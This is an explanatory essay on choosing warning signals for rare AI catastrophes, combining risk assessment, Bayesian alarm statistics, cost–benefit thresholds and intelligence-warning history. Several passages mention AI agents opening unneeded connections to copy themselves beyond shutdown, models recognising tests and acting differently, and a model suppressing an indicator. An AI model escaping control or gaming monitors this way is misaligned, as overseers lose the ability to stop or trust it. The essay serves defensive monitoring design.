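# Choosing which warning signs of rare AI catastrophes to monitor without a full risk calculation

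## What is a warning signal, and why choose one without calculating the risk?

A warning signal is an event or measurement that people watch because it tends to come before a serious failure. In AI safety, these failures are rare and very harmful, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping the control of the company running it. AI companies and regulators cannot watch every possible sign. A company's safety team might list a hundred, from a model's score on a virology test to an unexplained jump in the computing power it uses, but have enough staff to follow only ten. The team has to choose those ten even though nobody can yet say how probable any of these failures is.

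### The terms

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer stop, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. For example, a model might copy itself to outside servers and keep running there after its developer tries to shut it down.

An indicator is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that would suggest a particular failure is more likely to be developing. For the self-copying model, the team might choose the event of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) opening a network connection that its task does not need. An indication is an observation that the indicator has occurred, such as a log entry from last Tuesday showing that an agent opened such a connection. The team writes its indicators down before it knows which indications will arrive, because an odd log entry is easy to explain away without such a list.

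A precursor is a minor or contained event that shares part of the causal path of a serious accident. If an agent gets out of its test environment and engineers shut it down within the hour, it may have harmed nobody, but it has completed some of the steps that lead to a real loss of control. A tripwire is a threshold on an indicator that triggers a specific action chosen in advance. For example, a company might decide to suspend every copy of a model after three unexplained connections in a day. Lead time is the time between an indicator's appearance and the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. If the model is using those connections to copy itself elsewhere, the lead time runs from the first connection until the copy is complete and out of reach, which could be weeks or minutes.

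Lead time may be shortest in the worst cases. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a June 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), describes a class of extreme risks that are sudden or irreversible and that "typically lack adequate warning signs before manifesting fully". If that is right, an indicator that appears only once the harm has begun is useless, and the team has to look for earlier signs in what a model can do or how it behaves in tests.

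### What a full risk calculation needs

The alternative to choosing by judgement is to calculate. A full risk calculation, which engineers call probabilistic risk assessment, needs a list of the paths that lead to an accident, a probability for each path and a severity for each. In its simplest form the analyst multiplies each probability p by its severity s and adds up the results:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

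With those numbers, the team could choose signals much more easily, because it could see which steps on which paths account for most of the risk.

Civil aviation shows the method working. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation magazine Vertical, explains where such a figure comes from. In the 1970s there were roughly four accidents per million flight hours worldwide. If a tenth of them came from the aircraft's own systems, that makes four per ten million hours, and the objective became fewer than one per ten million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last step, which assumes that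 a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives each one in a billion. The tenth and the 100 are both round assumptions, so even this famously exact number depends partly on judgement.

No manufacturer can fly its aircraft long enough to confirm directly that accidents happen less than once in a billion hours. A run of n hours without an accident rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n, so confirmation would take about three billion accident-free hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the probabilities of smaller failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this technique to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards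 through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards, branching each time a safety system does or does not respond. Suppose that two pumps each fail once in a thousand demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million. If one power cut can disable both, the true figure may be far higher, so the analyst has to know how failures depend on one another as well as how often each occurs.

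Aviation regulators do not require a probability calculation for everything, though. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), exempts certain evacuation aids and emergency lighting from the probability requirement. The agency considers that the probability "cannot be determined" because too many different things can lead to an evacuation. It instead asks manufacturers for particular design features or reliability demonstrations, which it can check.

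### Why the inputs are missing for AI

With advanced AI, the first difficulty is listing the paths. Classical methods assume that analysts can identify most of the ways a system might fail before it fails. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues argue that this assumption does not hold for general-purpose models working in open-ended environments. *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats the same gap as the central limitation of current analysis, since analysts have not anticipated many of the possible catastrophes. An unlisted path adds nothing to the calculated risk, so an incomplete list makes the system look safer than it is.

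The probabilities are just as hard to estimate. There is little data from past incidents, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes an absence of relevant historical data for loss of control. Even when accidents are rare, aviation engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of components, but nobody can look up how often a given piece of a language model's neural network fails. A risk model also has to account for correlations between its uncertain quantities. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities form forty-five. Most current AI risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

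Any risk estimate an analyst did obtain would also go out of date quickly, because a new model, or a new tool attached to an old one, can change the odds. The estimate might also have been wrong from the start. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that some models can now tell an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. A failure rate measured in such tests may therefore not hold in use, however many tests the developer runs.

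Severity can also make the calculation fail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if there is even a negligible chance that a model causes an existential catastrophe, the severity term appears to be infinite. Multiplying it by any probability above zero then gives an infinite risk, so a system with a one-in-ten chance of disaster gets the same result as one with a one-in-a-billion chance. An analyst can avoid this by capping the severity, but the result then depends heavily on the cap, which is a value judgement.

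Some researchers think the field should pursue risk calculation anyway. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a discussion during the AI Action Summit in which participants listed the difficulties of copying aviation and nuclear limits. One reply was that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) similarly points out that nuclear power and aviation both moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment. That study applies a six-step method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Analysts pick representative scenarios, break each into a chain of events, establish how much harm occurs without AI, find measurements relevant to each link, such as test scores, have experts estimate how much AI changes each link, and combine the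 estimates statistically.

The method has so far produced nine models of cyberattacks. For these, the baseline in the third step can come from past cybercrime, but loss of control has no such history. Expert estimates do not replace the missing baseline, because, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, experts struggle to give informed answers without prior data to calibrate on. We may well get usable calculations for some kinds of misuse while still relying on judgement for loss of control.

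### Measuring capabilities instead

AI companies have mostly responded by measuring what their models can do, which is easier than estimating risk. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Koessler and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, prefer risk thresholds in principle because harm is what society cares about, but they find AI risk estimates too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely primarily on the capability thresholds.

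The industry takes a similar position. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between risk estimates, which are hard to produce, and the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. Four months later, the Forum still described AI risk quantification as nascent. By then it had set out a two-stage process in which a model that reaches a worrying capability triggers closer scrutiny, and the developer then judges whether its safeguards make further training or release acceptable. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still relied on capability thresholds but applied them unevenly.

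Participants in the OECD discussion gave a practical reason for the preference. A threshold is useful when somebody can assess a system against it, and governments and other outsiders can test capabilities themselves. The participants also considered it a weakness that nobody has a settled way to translate a level of risk into a level of capability.

Experts see less of an advantage in capability thresholds than these recommendations suggest. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed about equally that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23 on average) and that the limits of model testing make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21). Private-sector respondents agreed much less with the statement about testing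 (0.67) than everyone else did (1.46). The average response was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release.

Jackson and colleagues sharpened this criticism in September 2026. They argued that tests of this kind show whether a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or what the consequences would be. The harm also depends on who has access, what they want and how well defended their targets are. For loss of control, a test of what a model can do may also reveal little about what it tends to do. Capability thresholds are a sensible default while risk estimates remain poor. But a capability score is only one of the hundred candidates, and a team that filled all ten places with such scores would miss much of what happens after release.

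### Estimating, observing and acting

Arguments about thresholds often fail to separate three tasks. The first is estimating how probable a failure is and how bad it would be. The second is choosing which signs to monitor. The third is deciding at what point a sign should halt a training run or a release. A risk threshold bases the decision to act on an estimate of risk, while a capability threshold bases it on an observed capability. People can argue about whether a capability threshold is too strict without asking whether that capability was the right thing to measure.

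To choose what to observe, the safety team with ten places mainly needs comparisons. It can judge that unexplained network connections are far more common when an agent is escaping than when it is doing ordinary work, without knowing whether the chance of an escape this year is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The team does need to consider how likely a failure is when it weighs signs of one failure against signs of another, or estimates how many of its alarms will be false, but a rough range is often enough.

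Military planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research institute RAND. The report proposes the same approach for AI, with reassessments triggered by observable events, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves. It also favours comparing several imperfect signals over searching for one definitive measure.

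Three fields have long experience of choosing signals under such conditions. Intelligence services watch for surprise attacks by opponents who hide their preparations, so their experience is relevant to AI models that behave differently when tested. Public health authorities choose which diseases and symptoms to track, and outbreaks recur often enough for them to count misses and false alarms. AI developers can so far do this only for minor incidents. The third field is horizon scanning, an organised search for early signs of threats and opportunities that are still poorly recognised. Governments and research groups use it when nobody has yet named the danger and there is no list of indicators to start from.

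## What makes one signal more worth watching than another?

A safety team that can monitor only ten of a hundred candidate signals has to compare how well each one distinguishes a developing failure from ordinary activity. An unexplained network connection, for example, may only be software checking for updates. The team needs to estimate how often a signal appears during developing failures and during ordinary activity before it can interpret an alarm.

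### How often an alarm is right

An indicator's sensitivity is the share of developing failures in which it appears. Its specificity is the share of harmless cases in which it does not appear, and its false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. Someone who has just received an alarm wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are real. This depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the failure develops.

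Suppose a failure is developing in 1 of every 1,000 deployments of an agent, and an indicator appears in 90% of those deployments (its sensitivity) and 5% of the others (its false-alarm rate). Out of 100,000 deployments, the indicator would appear in 90 of the 100 with a developing failure and 4,995 of the 99,900 without one. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, would be real.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of rates. Write p for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate. A deployment is failing and raises an alarm with probability sp. It is harmless and raises an alarm with probability f(1 − p). The real share of all alarms is therefore:

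positive predictive value = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The result is low mostly because the failure is rare. If one deployment in ten were failing, the same indicator's alarms would be right two times out of three. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, likewise warn that when disease outbreaks are very rare, an alarm is more likely to be false than true even if specificity is high.

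Diagnosticity, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is how much more often an indicator appears when the failure is developing than when it is not. Here it is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. As *Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts* explains, it does not depend on the prior probability, and an alarm multiplies the prior odds by it. An alarm therefore raises the odds of failure from 1:999 to 18:999, which is again a probability of about 1.8%. For half of all alarms to be real at this base rate, the diagnosticity would have to be 999. With 90% sensitivity, that means a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%.

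The team should also check what each rate counts. A 5% false-alarm rate per deployment is very different from 5% per day, which would mean about 18 false alarms a year from one harmless agent running continuously. Noufaily and colleagues measure false alarms per day but also report whether an algorithm flags an outbreak at least once. Detection at least once is the more useful measure of sensitivity for a catastrophe, because one alarm in time is enough.

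### What a second signal adds

Now suppose the team adds a second indicator of equal quality and acts only when both appear. Suppose also that the two are independent among failing deployments and, separately, among harmless ones, so that within either group, the presence of one doesn't make the other more or less likely. The second indicator then appears in 81 of the 90 real cases and in about 250 of the 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real rises to 81 out of 331, or about 24%.

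The pair improves on the first indicator alone but misses more failures, 19% instead of 10%. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, show that in general, requiring every medical test to be positive lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, while acting on any positive test does the reverse. If the safety team acted on either indicator, it would catch 99% of failures, but only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

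A second indicator adds nothing if it duplicates the first. If both come from programs reading the same log, they always appear together, and the share of alarms that are real stays at 1.8%. Most pairs of indicators are somewhere between duplicate and independent. Suppose software updates tend to trigger both indicators, so that half of the first one's false alarms also set off the second. Then 81 of nearly 2,600 double alarms are real, which is only about 3%.

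A signal's independence from other signals is as valuable as its accuracy, and harder to establish. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. For example, if equally precise estimates have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten of them is as good as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two independent ones.

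Often the team will not know the correlation between signals. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, look for the strategy with the best guaranteed result under the worst possible correlation. With two possible states (such as failing or harmless) and two possible actions (such as suspend or continue), that strategy is to use one source and ignore the rest. This standard is very cautious, and the result changes when there are more states or actions. Still, a team that has never checked whether its false alarms coincide should be slow to treat two alarms as much better than one.

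### When watching pays

An indicator that is wrong 98% of the time may still deserve one of ten places on a watchlist, depending on how much harm a false alarm causes and how much a real one prevents.

Consider one indicator over one year. Let p now be the probability that the failure develops during the year. Watching costs c whatever happens. With probability ps, the failure develops and the indicator appears, and the company avoids a loss B (counted after subtracting the cost of responding). With probability (1 − p)f, nothing is wrong but the indicator appears anyway, and the company pays a for the false alarm. Watching is worthwhile when

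psB − (1 − p)fa − c > 0

Collecting the terms that contain p gives the break-even probability:

p > (c + fa) / (sB + fa)

Suppose watching an indicator costs $2 million a year, and a harmless year has a 0.2 chance of a false alarm costing $10 million. The indicator catches half of all failures, and timely action avoids a $10 billion loss. The top of the fraction is $2 million for watching plus $2 million in expected false-alarm costs. The bottom is $5 billion in expected avoided losses plus the same $2 million in false-alarm costs. The break-even probability of failure is therefore about 1 in 1,250 a year.

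The expert who judges the signal only has to say whether the failure is more likely than 1 in 1,250 a year, not how likely it is. Two experts who put it at 1 in 20 and 1 in 500 disagree by a factor of 25 but can still agree to watch the signal. This helps considerably because, as Jackson and colleagues note, researchers in the field often contest the key parameters.

The formula is old. In 1884 the philosopher Charles Peirce valued tornado forecasts by weighing the benefit of correct predictions against the loss from false ones, and in 1980 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the threshold itself for medical tests. Böttcher and Felder trace this history and give an example where testing isn't worthwhile under the formula. Under their assumptions about prostate cancer, including that a biopsy helps an ill man four times as much as it harms a healthy one, testing is worthwhile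 only if the probability of disease is above roughly 10%. A German man's ten-year probability of developing the disease is 6.7% even at age 75. AI catastrophes may be much less likely than that, but the losses are so large that watching for them is usually worthwhile by the same calculation.

Experts' estimates for AI are mostly far above the example's threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave separate ratings over repeated rounds and saw the group's answers between rounds. They judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. A 10% chance spread evenly over five years is about 1 in 48 a year.

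Those estimates cover broad categories of risk across the whole world, but a company watches particular paths. If one path carried a hundredth of that risk, its probability would be about 1 in 4,800 a year, which is below the break-even probability of 1 in 1,250. But if the avoidable loss were $100 billion instead of the example's $10 billion, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 12,500 and the signal would still pass.

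The value of B depends on whose losses it includes. The Delphi study argues that the public currently bears costs that AI developers should bear. If a company would lose only $100 million of the $10 billion and counts only its own loss, its break-even probability is 1 in 13 a year. It would therefore reject a signal that a regulator should want it to watch.

There can also be an upper limit. Suppose the company could take the same $10 million action without waiting for an alarm. Waiting then has a cost of its own, because the indicator misses half of all failures. Böttcher and Felder's formula for this limit is

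((1 − f)a − c) / ((1 − f)a + (1 − s)B)

which comes to about 1 in 835 a year. Anyone who thinks the failure is likelier than that should act straight away, which leaves a very narrow range in which the signal is useful. The limit applies if the action is, for example, a repair to a known weakness, and the company should then probably just make the repair. It matters much less if the alarm shows which model to suspend and when, since suspending every model all year would cost far more than $10 million.

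### Screening is easier than ranking

The break-even test becomes too easy to pass when B is very large, which is a milder version of the problem with infinite severity. If the avoidable loss is $1 trillion and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 1 in 125,000 a year. Even an indicator that catches only one failure in a hundred would be worth watching at any probability above 1 in 2,500 a year. Nearly all of the team's hundred candidates would pass, but the team can watch only ten.

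The team could rank the candidates by net value, psB − (1 − p)fa − c, but that would again require an estimate of p. Suppose monitoring network connections has the costs and error rates in the $10 billion example. Reading every agent's complete activity log would catch 80% of failures instead of 50%, but cost $5 million a year and raise the chance of a false alarm from 0.2 to 0.6. Reading the logs has the higher net value only if the probability of failure exceeds about 1 in 430 a year. Experts with different estimates of p could therefore agree that both signals are worth watching but disagree about which to add if there is room for only one more.

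A single accuracy score does not show how a signal's error rate depends on how common the event is. *Beyond accuracy* compares two medical tests with the same score on a common index, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. One test misses fewer ill patients, and the other raises fewer false alarms. When the share of ill patients rises from 20% to 30%, the first test makes slightly fewer errors per patient and the second makes more.

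The ranking of two signals is independent of p only when one catches at least as many failures as the other, raises no more false alarms, costs no more to watch and saves at least as much when it is right. *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, similarly rules out any test that is no more useful and no cheaper than an available alternative, unless the test has some benefit that the analysis leaves out. The team can use this rule to remove some candidates without arguing about probabilities. For the rest, it has to use a rough range for p and check whether the order changes across that range.

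A huge B simplifies the ranking in one way, because sensitivity starts to outweigh everything else. At a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $1 trillion, one extra percentage point of sensitivity is worth $10 million a year, which is what one false alarm a year would cost. But nobody can judge the sensitivity of an AI warning signal to within a percentage point, so the formula would rank the candidates mostly by the errors in the experts' guesses.

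### Could the signal change a decision?

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected result of choosing with the information minus the expected result of choosing without it. If the company would make the same choice whatever the signal showed, the signal has no value by this definition. A virology score that is published in a report but cannot lead the company to delay a release or add a safeguard has no decision value, however accurate it is. Doctors follow the same principle. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* advises testing only if the result may change what the clinician does, and observes that where malaria is common and there is no test, fever alone is reason enough to treat a child.

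An indicator is therefore worth monitoring only if people know what to do when it appears. Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, criticises the US Department of Homeland Security's colour-coded terrorism alerts because it was unclear what an alert meant and what anyone should do about it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that the people watching must have the authority and skill to intervene, and that the intervention must be feasible at the time. An engineer who sees the unexplained connection at 3 a.m. but needs a vice-president's approval to suspend the agent may be unable to do anything useful.

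Some researchers instead use "value of information" to mean how much a signal would change a person's beliefs. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to warning signs of human extinction caused by AI before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) and turned their suggestions into 75 questions about observable events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the probability of extinction. The measure combines both estimates, so an event that would change the forecast a lot still scores low if it almost certainly won't happen.

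The most informative event compared was large-scale deaths caused by AI followed by an inadequate response, which would remove an expected 6.34% of the forecasters' uncertainty. That figure is larger than it sounds. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, and sees a one-in-ten chance of an event that would raise it to 5%, expects that event to settle only about 9% of the uncertainty. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Asking experts what would change their minds therefore seems to produce better candidates than picking the most popular questions.

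The experts and the superforecasters disagreed about which signs were best, though. The experts found it most informative if, by 2070, no highly capable AI system passes tests of alignment (whether it does what its developers intend). That sign ranked seventh of 13 for the superforecasters. The feasibility of extinction-level pathogens by 2030 ranked fourth for the superforecasters and twelfth for the experts. With only eight people in one group and 11 in the other, these differences could be noise. A high-scoring sign is also not necessarily a good warning. Large-scale deaths may come decades before extinction, but a company that waits for them has already failed to do most of what its monitoring was for.

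### The remaining criteria

Without enough lead time, a signal is evidence but not a warning, so the team should compare the lead time with the time needed to notice the signal, decide and act. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models tests of what AI systems can do and identifies two ways the tests can fail, by giving a biased estimate of the danger or by detecting too late that a model has crossed a threshold. If a company tests every three months and a dangerous capability appears the day after a test, the company may lose nearly three months of lead time.

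Responding to weaker evidence gives the team more lead time but also more false alarms. Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, models this trade-off and includes people's memory of earlier alerts, since those who have seen many false ones respond less to the next. The break-even formula leaves out this effect. At exactly 1 in 1,250 a year, only about one alarm in 500 from the example's indicator would be real. An engineer might see eight false alarms and no real ones over a whole career. I would expect the engineer to stop responding long before the break-even formula would justify it.

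Observability is whether the team can get the information. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues, which are hard to use when they are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. A sign must also occur often enough to learn from. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and a student estimated that problems with heat-shield tiles had about a 1 in 1,000 chance per flight of causing the loss of a space shuttle. They based this partly on evidence that some tiles were poorly bonded. A NASA contractor later used the number of tiles lost in flight instead. Only one had been lost in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it returned to about 1 in 1,000. Weak bonds were the better precursor, because technicians could find them on the ground before any tile was lost.

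A less accurate signal can be the better choice if it takes less money and staff attention to monitor. In Böttcher and Felder's colorectal cancer example, a $19 stool test is the best choice when the disease is rare and the benefit of treatment is large, although combinations with a $649 DNA test and a $1,400 colonoscopy are more accurate. A signal is also more useful if it is independent of those already chosen. Once the team has picked nine signals, the tenth should come from a different source of data or cover a different path to failure, even if another candidate looks better by itself.

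Resistance to manipulation matters because an AI model, or a company under pressure to release it, may have reasons to suppress a signal. If a model that recognises tests lowers an indicator's sensitivity from 90% to 5%, while false alarms stay at 5%, the diagnosticity falls from 18 to 1, and neither an alarm nor the absence of one provides any information.

Experts can rate several of these qualities without estimating probabilities. Proactive Worldwide (2019), a business-intelligence consultancy, published five-point scales for three of them and credits the method to Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson's handbook for intelligence analysts.

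| Score | Timeliness: when the sign appears | Diagnosticity: what the sign points to | Observability: who has the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than a week before the event, or during it | Several possible futures | Only a few people |
| 2 | One week to one month before | One future, without ruling out others | Senior managers |
| 3 | One to three months before | One future, if other signs confirm it | Many people inside the company |
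| 4 | Three to six months before | One future, strongly, with little or no confirmation needed | Many insiders, and perhaps obscure publications |
| 5 | More than six months before | One future only | The public |

An AI safety team would need to change the scales before using them. An agent might copy itself in minutes, so a single lowest score for everything under a week is too coarse. The diagnosticity scale gives higher scores to signs that fit only one future, but such a sign could still appear in only one failure out of a hundred, so the team needs a separate rating for sensitivity. The consultancy also prefers information in the middle of the observability scale because public information gives a business no advantage over its competitors, but a safety team doesn't have that reason to avoid public information.

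Adding up the scores can also mislead. Proactive Worldwide gives four sample indicators to sort, and two of them tie for the highest total, at 11 out of 15. One scores 3 for diagnosticity, 5 for observability and 3 for timeliness. The other scores 5, 1 and 5, so it would be an excellent warning but is very hard to observe. Setting a minimum score for each criterion would remove the second indicator before the scores are added.

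## How do intelligence services choose warning signs, and how well have they done?

Intelligence analysts, from whom Proactive Worldwide borrowed its scales, have drawn up lists of warning signs for surprise attacks since the late 1940s. Cynthia Grabo worked on such warnings for the US government for three decades. She describes her method in *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a shortened version of a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s.

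### Working backwards from the attack

Grabo starts by asking what a country must do before it can attack. At a minimum it has to supply its forces, move them or put them on alert, and give the order. For a larger war it may also call up reservists, take trucks from civilian firms and prepare its public for war. Analysts turn these steps into a list of indicators, using logic, history, the country's military doctrine and its behaviour in its last real crisis. They learn most from a crisis that ended in fighting, because when one ends without fighting they can't be sure which of the things they saw were preparations to attack.

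The items need to be specific. A list may break "mobilisation" into a dozen separate actions. For example, if a country's law lets the army recall reservists for only three months in peacetime, analysts should take notice when the army keeps them for a fourth.

Some warning signs deserve much more weight than others. Grabo trusts preparations that are expensive, disruptive and rare in peacetime, such as calling up half a million reservists for long service. These are highly diagnostic because a government that only wants to frighten its neighbour can do so with less expense and disruption. Hostile propaganda is much less diagnostic, because governments produce it in many disputes that never lead to war.

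Analysts can also keep a chronology of anything that might be relevant, ordered by when each event happened rather than when the report arrived. Suppose reports in March, April and May describe events from the first week of February. They look unrelated as they arrive, but seeing them together in the chronology suggests that someone made a decision in late January. Grabo considers this the most useful tool for warning analysts, though few of them make the effort. She also advises them to keep old files. For ten years hardly anyone asked for the studies of how the Soviet Union had put down the Hungarian revolt of 1956, until analysts needed to judge in the summer of 1968 whether it would invade Czechoslovakia.

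The last step is to judge the whole pattern, usually from a small sample of the activity. A conventional military analyst counts a unit as mobilised only when there is proof for that unit. A warning analyst who learns that one regiment near the border has drawn its ammunition assumes that others probably have too. Demanding proof can be slow: American analysts took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65. Inferring from a sample is faster and misses less, but it should also produce more false alarms.

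To guard against these, Grabo wants analysts to compare each piece of evidence with several hypotheses. They should ask whether it looks like preparation for full-scale war, for something short of war or for peace, or whether it has no bearing on any of them. She expects this to stop a group from ignoring an explanation because it is frightening or unpopular. Researchers have since tested similar methods in experiments.

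### What a list cannot do

Grabo is sceptical of the lists themselves. She writes that ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even a major mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the actions on a comprehensive list, and an intelligence service will detect only some of those. Suppose a list has 200 items, 40 of them occur before a war, and the service sees ten. If it also sees six or seven in an ordinary month, the count alone is a poor warning. The strength of the warning depends on whether the ten include things that almost never happen in peacetime.

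The lists were also less useful in daily work than outsiders assumed. Officers in the field often kept them in a safe and never looked at them. Analysts who had helped write a list rarely needed to consult it, and Grabo thinks they may have gained most from writing it, because they had to work out in detail how the other side would go to war.

Early lists sorted warning signs into long-range, intermediate and short-range. Analysts mostly gave this up because the same action could come months or hours before an attack. In May 1968, one Soviet regiment near Czechoslovakia reportedly received its ammunition, normally a late step, and then had it taken away. The Soviet Union invaded in August. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army had completed all its preparations in a few days. Proactive Worldwide's timeliness scale has the same problem as the early lists, because it gives each sign a single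 lead time. New signs may also become scarcer just before an attack, because the attacker has finished preparing and is waiting. An analyst who reads only the latest reports may then conclude that the danger has passed.

Grabo would include an indicator even if the service is unlikely to detect it, in case somebody gets lucky. This makes sense for a long list, where an extra line adds almost no work, though it seems to conflict with the rule that a sign must be observable. A team whose list has only ten places has no room for such indicators. Intelligence services had a similar problem and sometimes issued a short list of the most critical items alongside the full one.

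### Capabilities and intentions

Soldiers have long held that intelligence officers should estimate what an enemy can do and not guess what he intends. Grabo agrees that a commander in the field should prepare for whatever the enemy can do, but she doesn't accept the common belief behind the rule, that capabilities are easy to measure and intentions are impossible to know.

Capabilities are often hard to measure. In the 1950s the United States considerably overestimated Soviet missile forces. In most of the post-war crises that Grabo reviews, intelligence services underestimated how many troops the other side was gathering. Intentions are sometimes easier to judge. During the Vietnam War, American analysts had little doubt that North Vietnam meant to send enough supplies south through Laos to keep its units fighting, but they struggled to estimate how much arrived.

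Grabo herself argues that analysts should infer intentions largely from capabilities. Governments don't usually pay for a huge build-up of offensive forces unless they expect to use them, so a sudden build-up is often the best single sign of intent. It isn't proof, because the other side may give in first or the two may settle. An analyst who believes that an attack would be irrational should still report the build-up in full before offering that opinion. Grabo had seen analysts play down or omit evidence of a build-up because they had already decided that no attack would come.

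### When a warning counts as a warning

According to Grabo, a warning "does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. An analyst has not given a warning if he keeps his certainty of an attack to himself, or if he puts the danger on the ninth page of a report when the minister reads only the first paragraph. A sentence such as "the enemy can attack if he chooses to" may even reassure the minister, because it suggests that the enemy has not yet decided. Grabo wants analysts to repeat a warning and make it explicit each time.

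A warning is wasted if the policymaker understands it but doesn't act. As she puts it, soldiers killed in an attack are just as dead if their commander was told to expect it. In decision theory, the value of information likewise depends on whether it could change a decision.

### Six warnings

American indicator lists were about two years old when war began in Korea in 1950. They treated the communist countries as one bloc and had little on how China would go to war. China's actions that autumn would still have matched almost any list. It massed troops in Manchuria, next to North Korea, and on 3 October it told the Indian ambassador that it would enter the war if American and United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel, which divided the two Koreas. President Truman and General MacArthur, who commanded those forces, met on 15 October and both thought that China would probably stay out.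 The first reports of Chinese troops in Korea came on about 26 October, and the Americans soon took prisoners and identified Chinese units. By 15 November the responsible intelligence committee in Washington had given what Grabo considers a substantial warning of a major intervention. Nobody ordered MacArthur's army to halt its advance or prepare defences, and on 26 November, a month after the first contact, the Chinese launched a massive offensive.

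By 1961 the Americans had a special list of warning signs for Berlin. Refugees were pouring out of East Germany through the city, and analysts expected the communist authorities to stop them. The signs they saw suggested that East Germany would close the routes into Berlin from its own countryside. Instead, on 13 August, it closed the border inside the city, and later built the Wall. Grabo usually complains that people ignored the indications, but in this case she finds hardly any that were missed. The analysts had reasoned well from what they saw, but they were too confident that their excellent sources in East Berlin would learn of any plan.

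In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped troops and nuclear missiles to Cuba. The Americans picked up nothing unusual inside the Soviet Union, not even a rumour, and noticed the operation only at sea and in Cuba. There had been other oddities since early in the year, including signs that Moscow expected to settle the dispute over Berlin within months. One group of American analysts studied the Soviet Union and Berlin while another studied Latin America, and almost nobody connected events in the two regions. The experts on the Soviet Union were generally the least willing to believe that it would put missiles in Cuba. The Americans found the missiles on 15 October, and President Kennedy announced the discovery a week later. The Soviet Union then agreed to remove them because, in Grabo's view, it expected an American attack.

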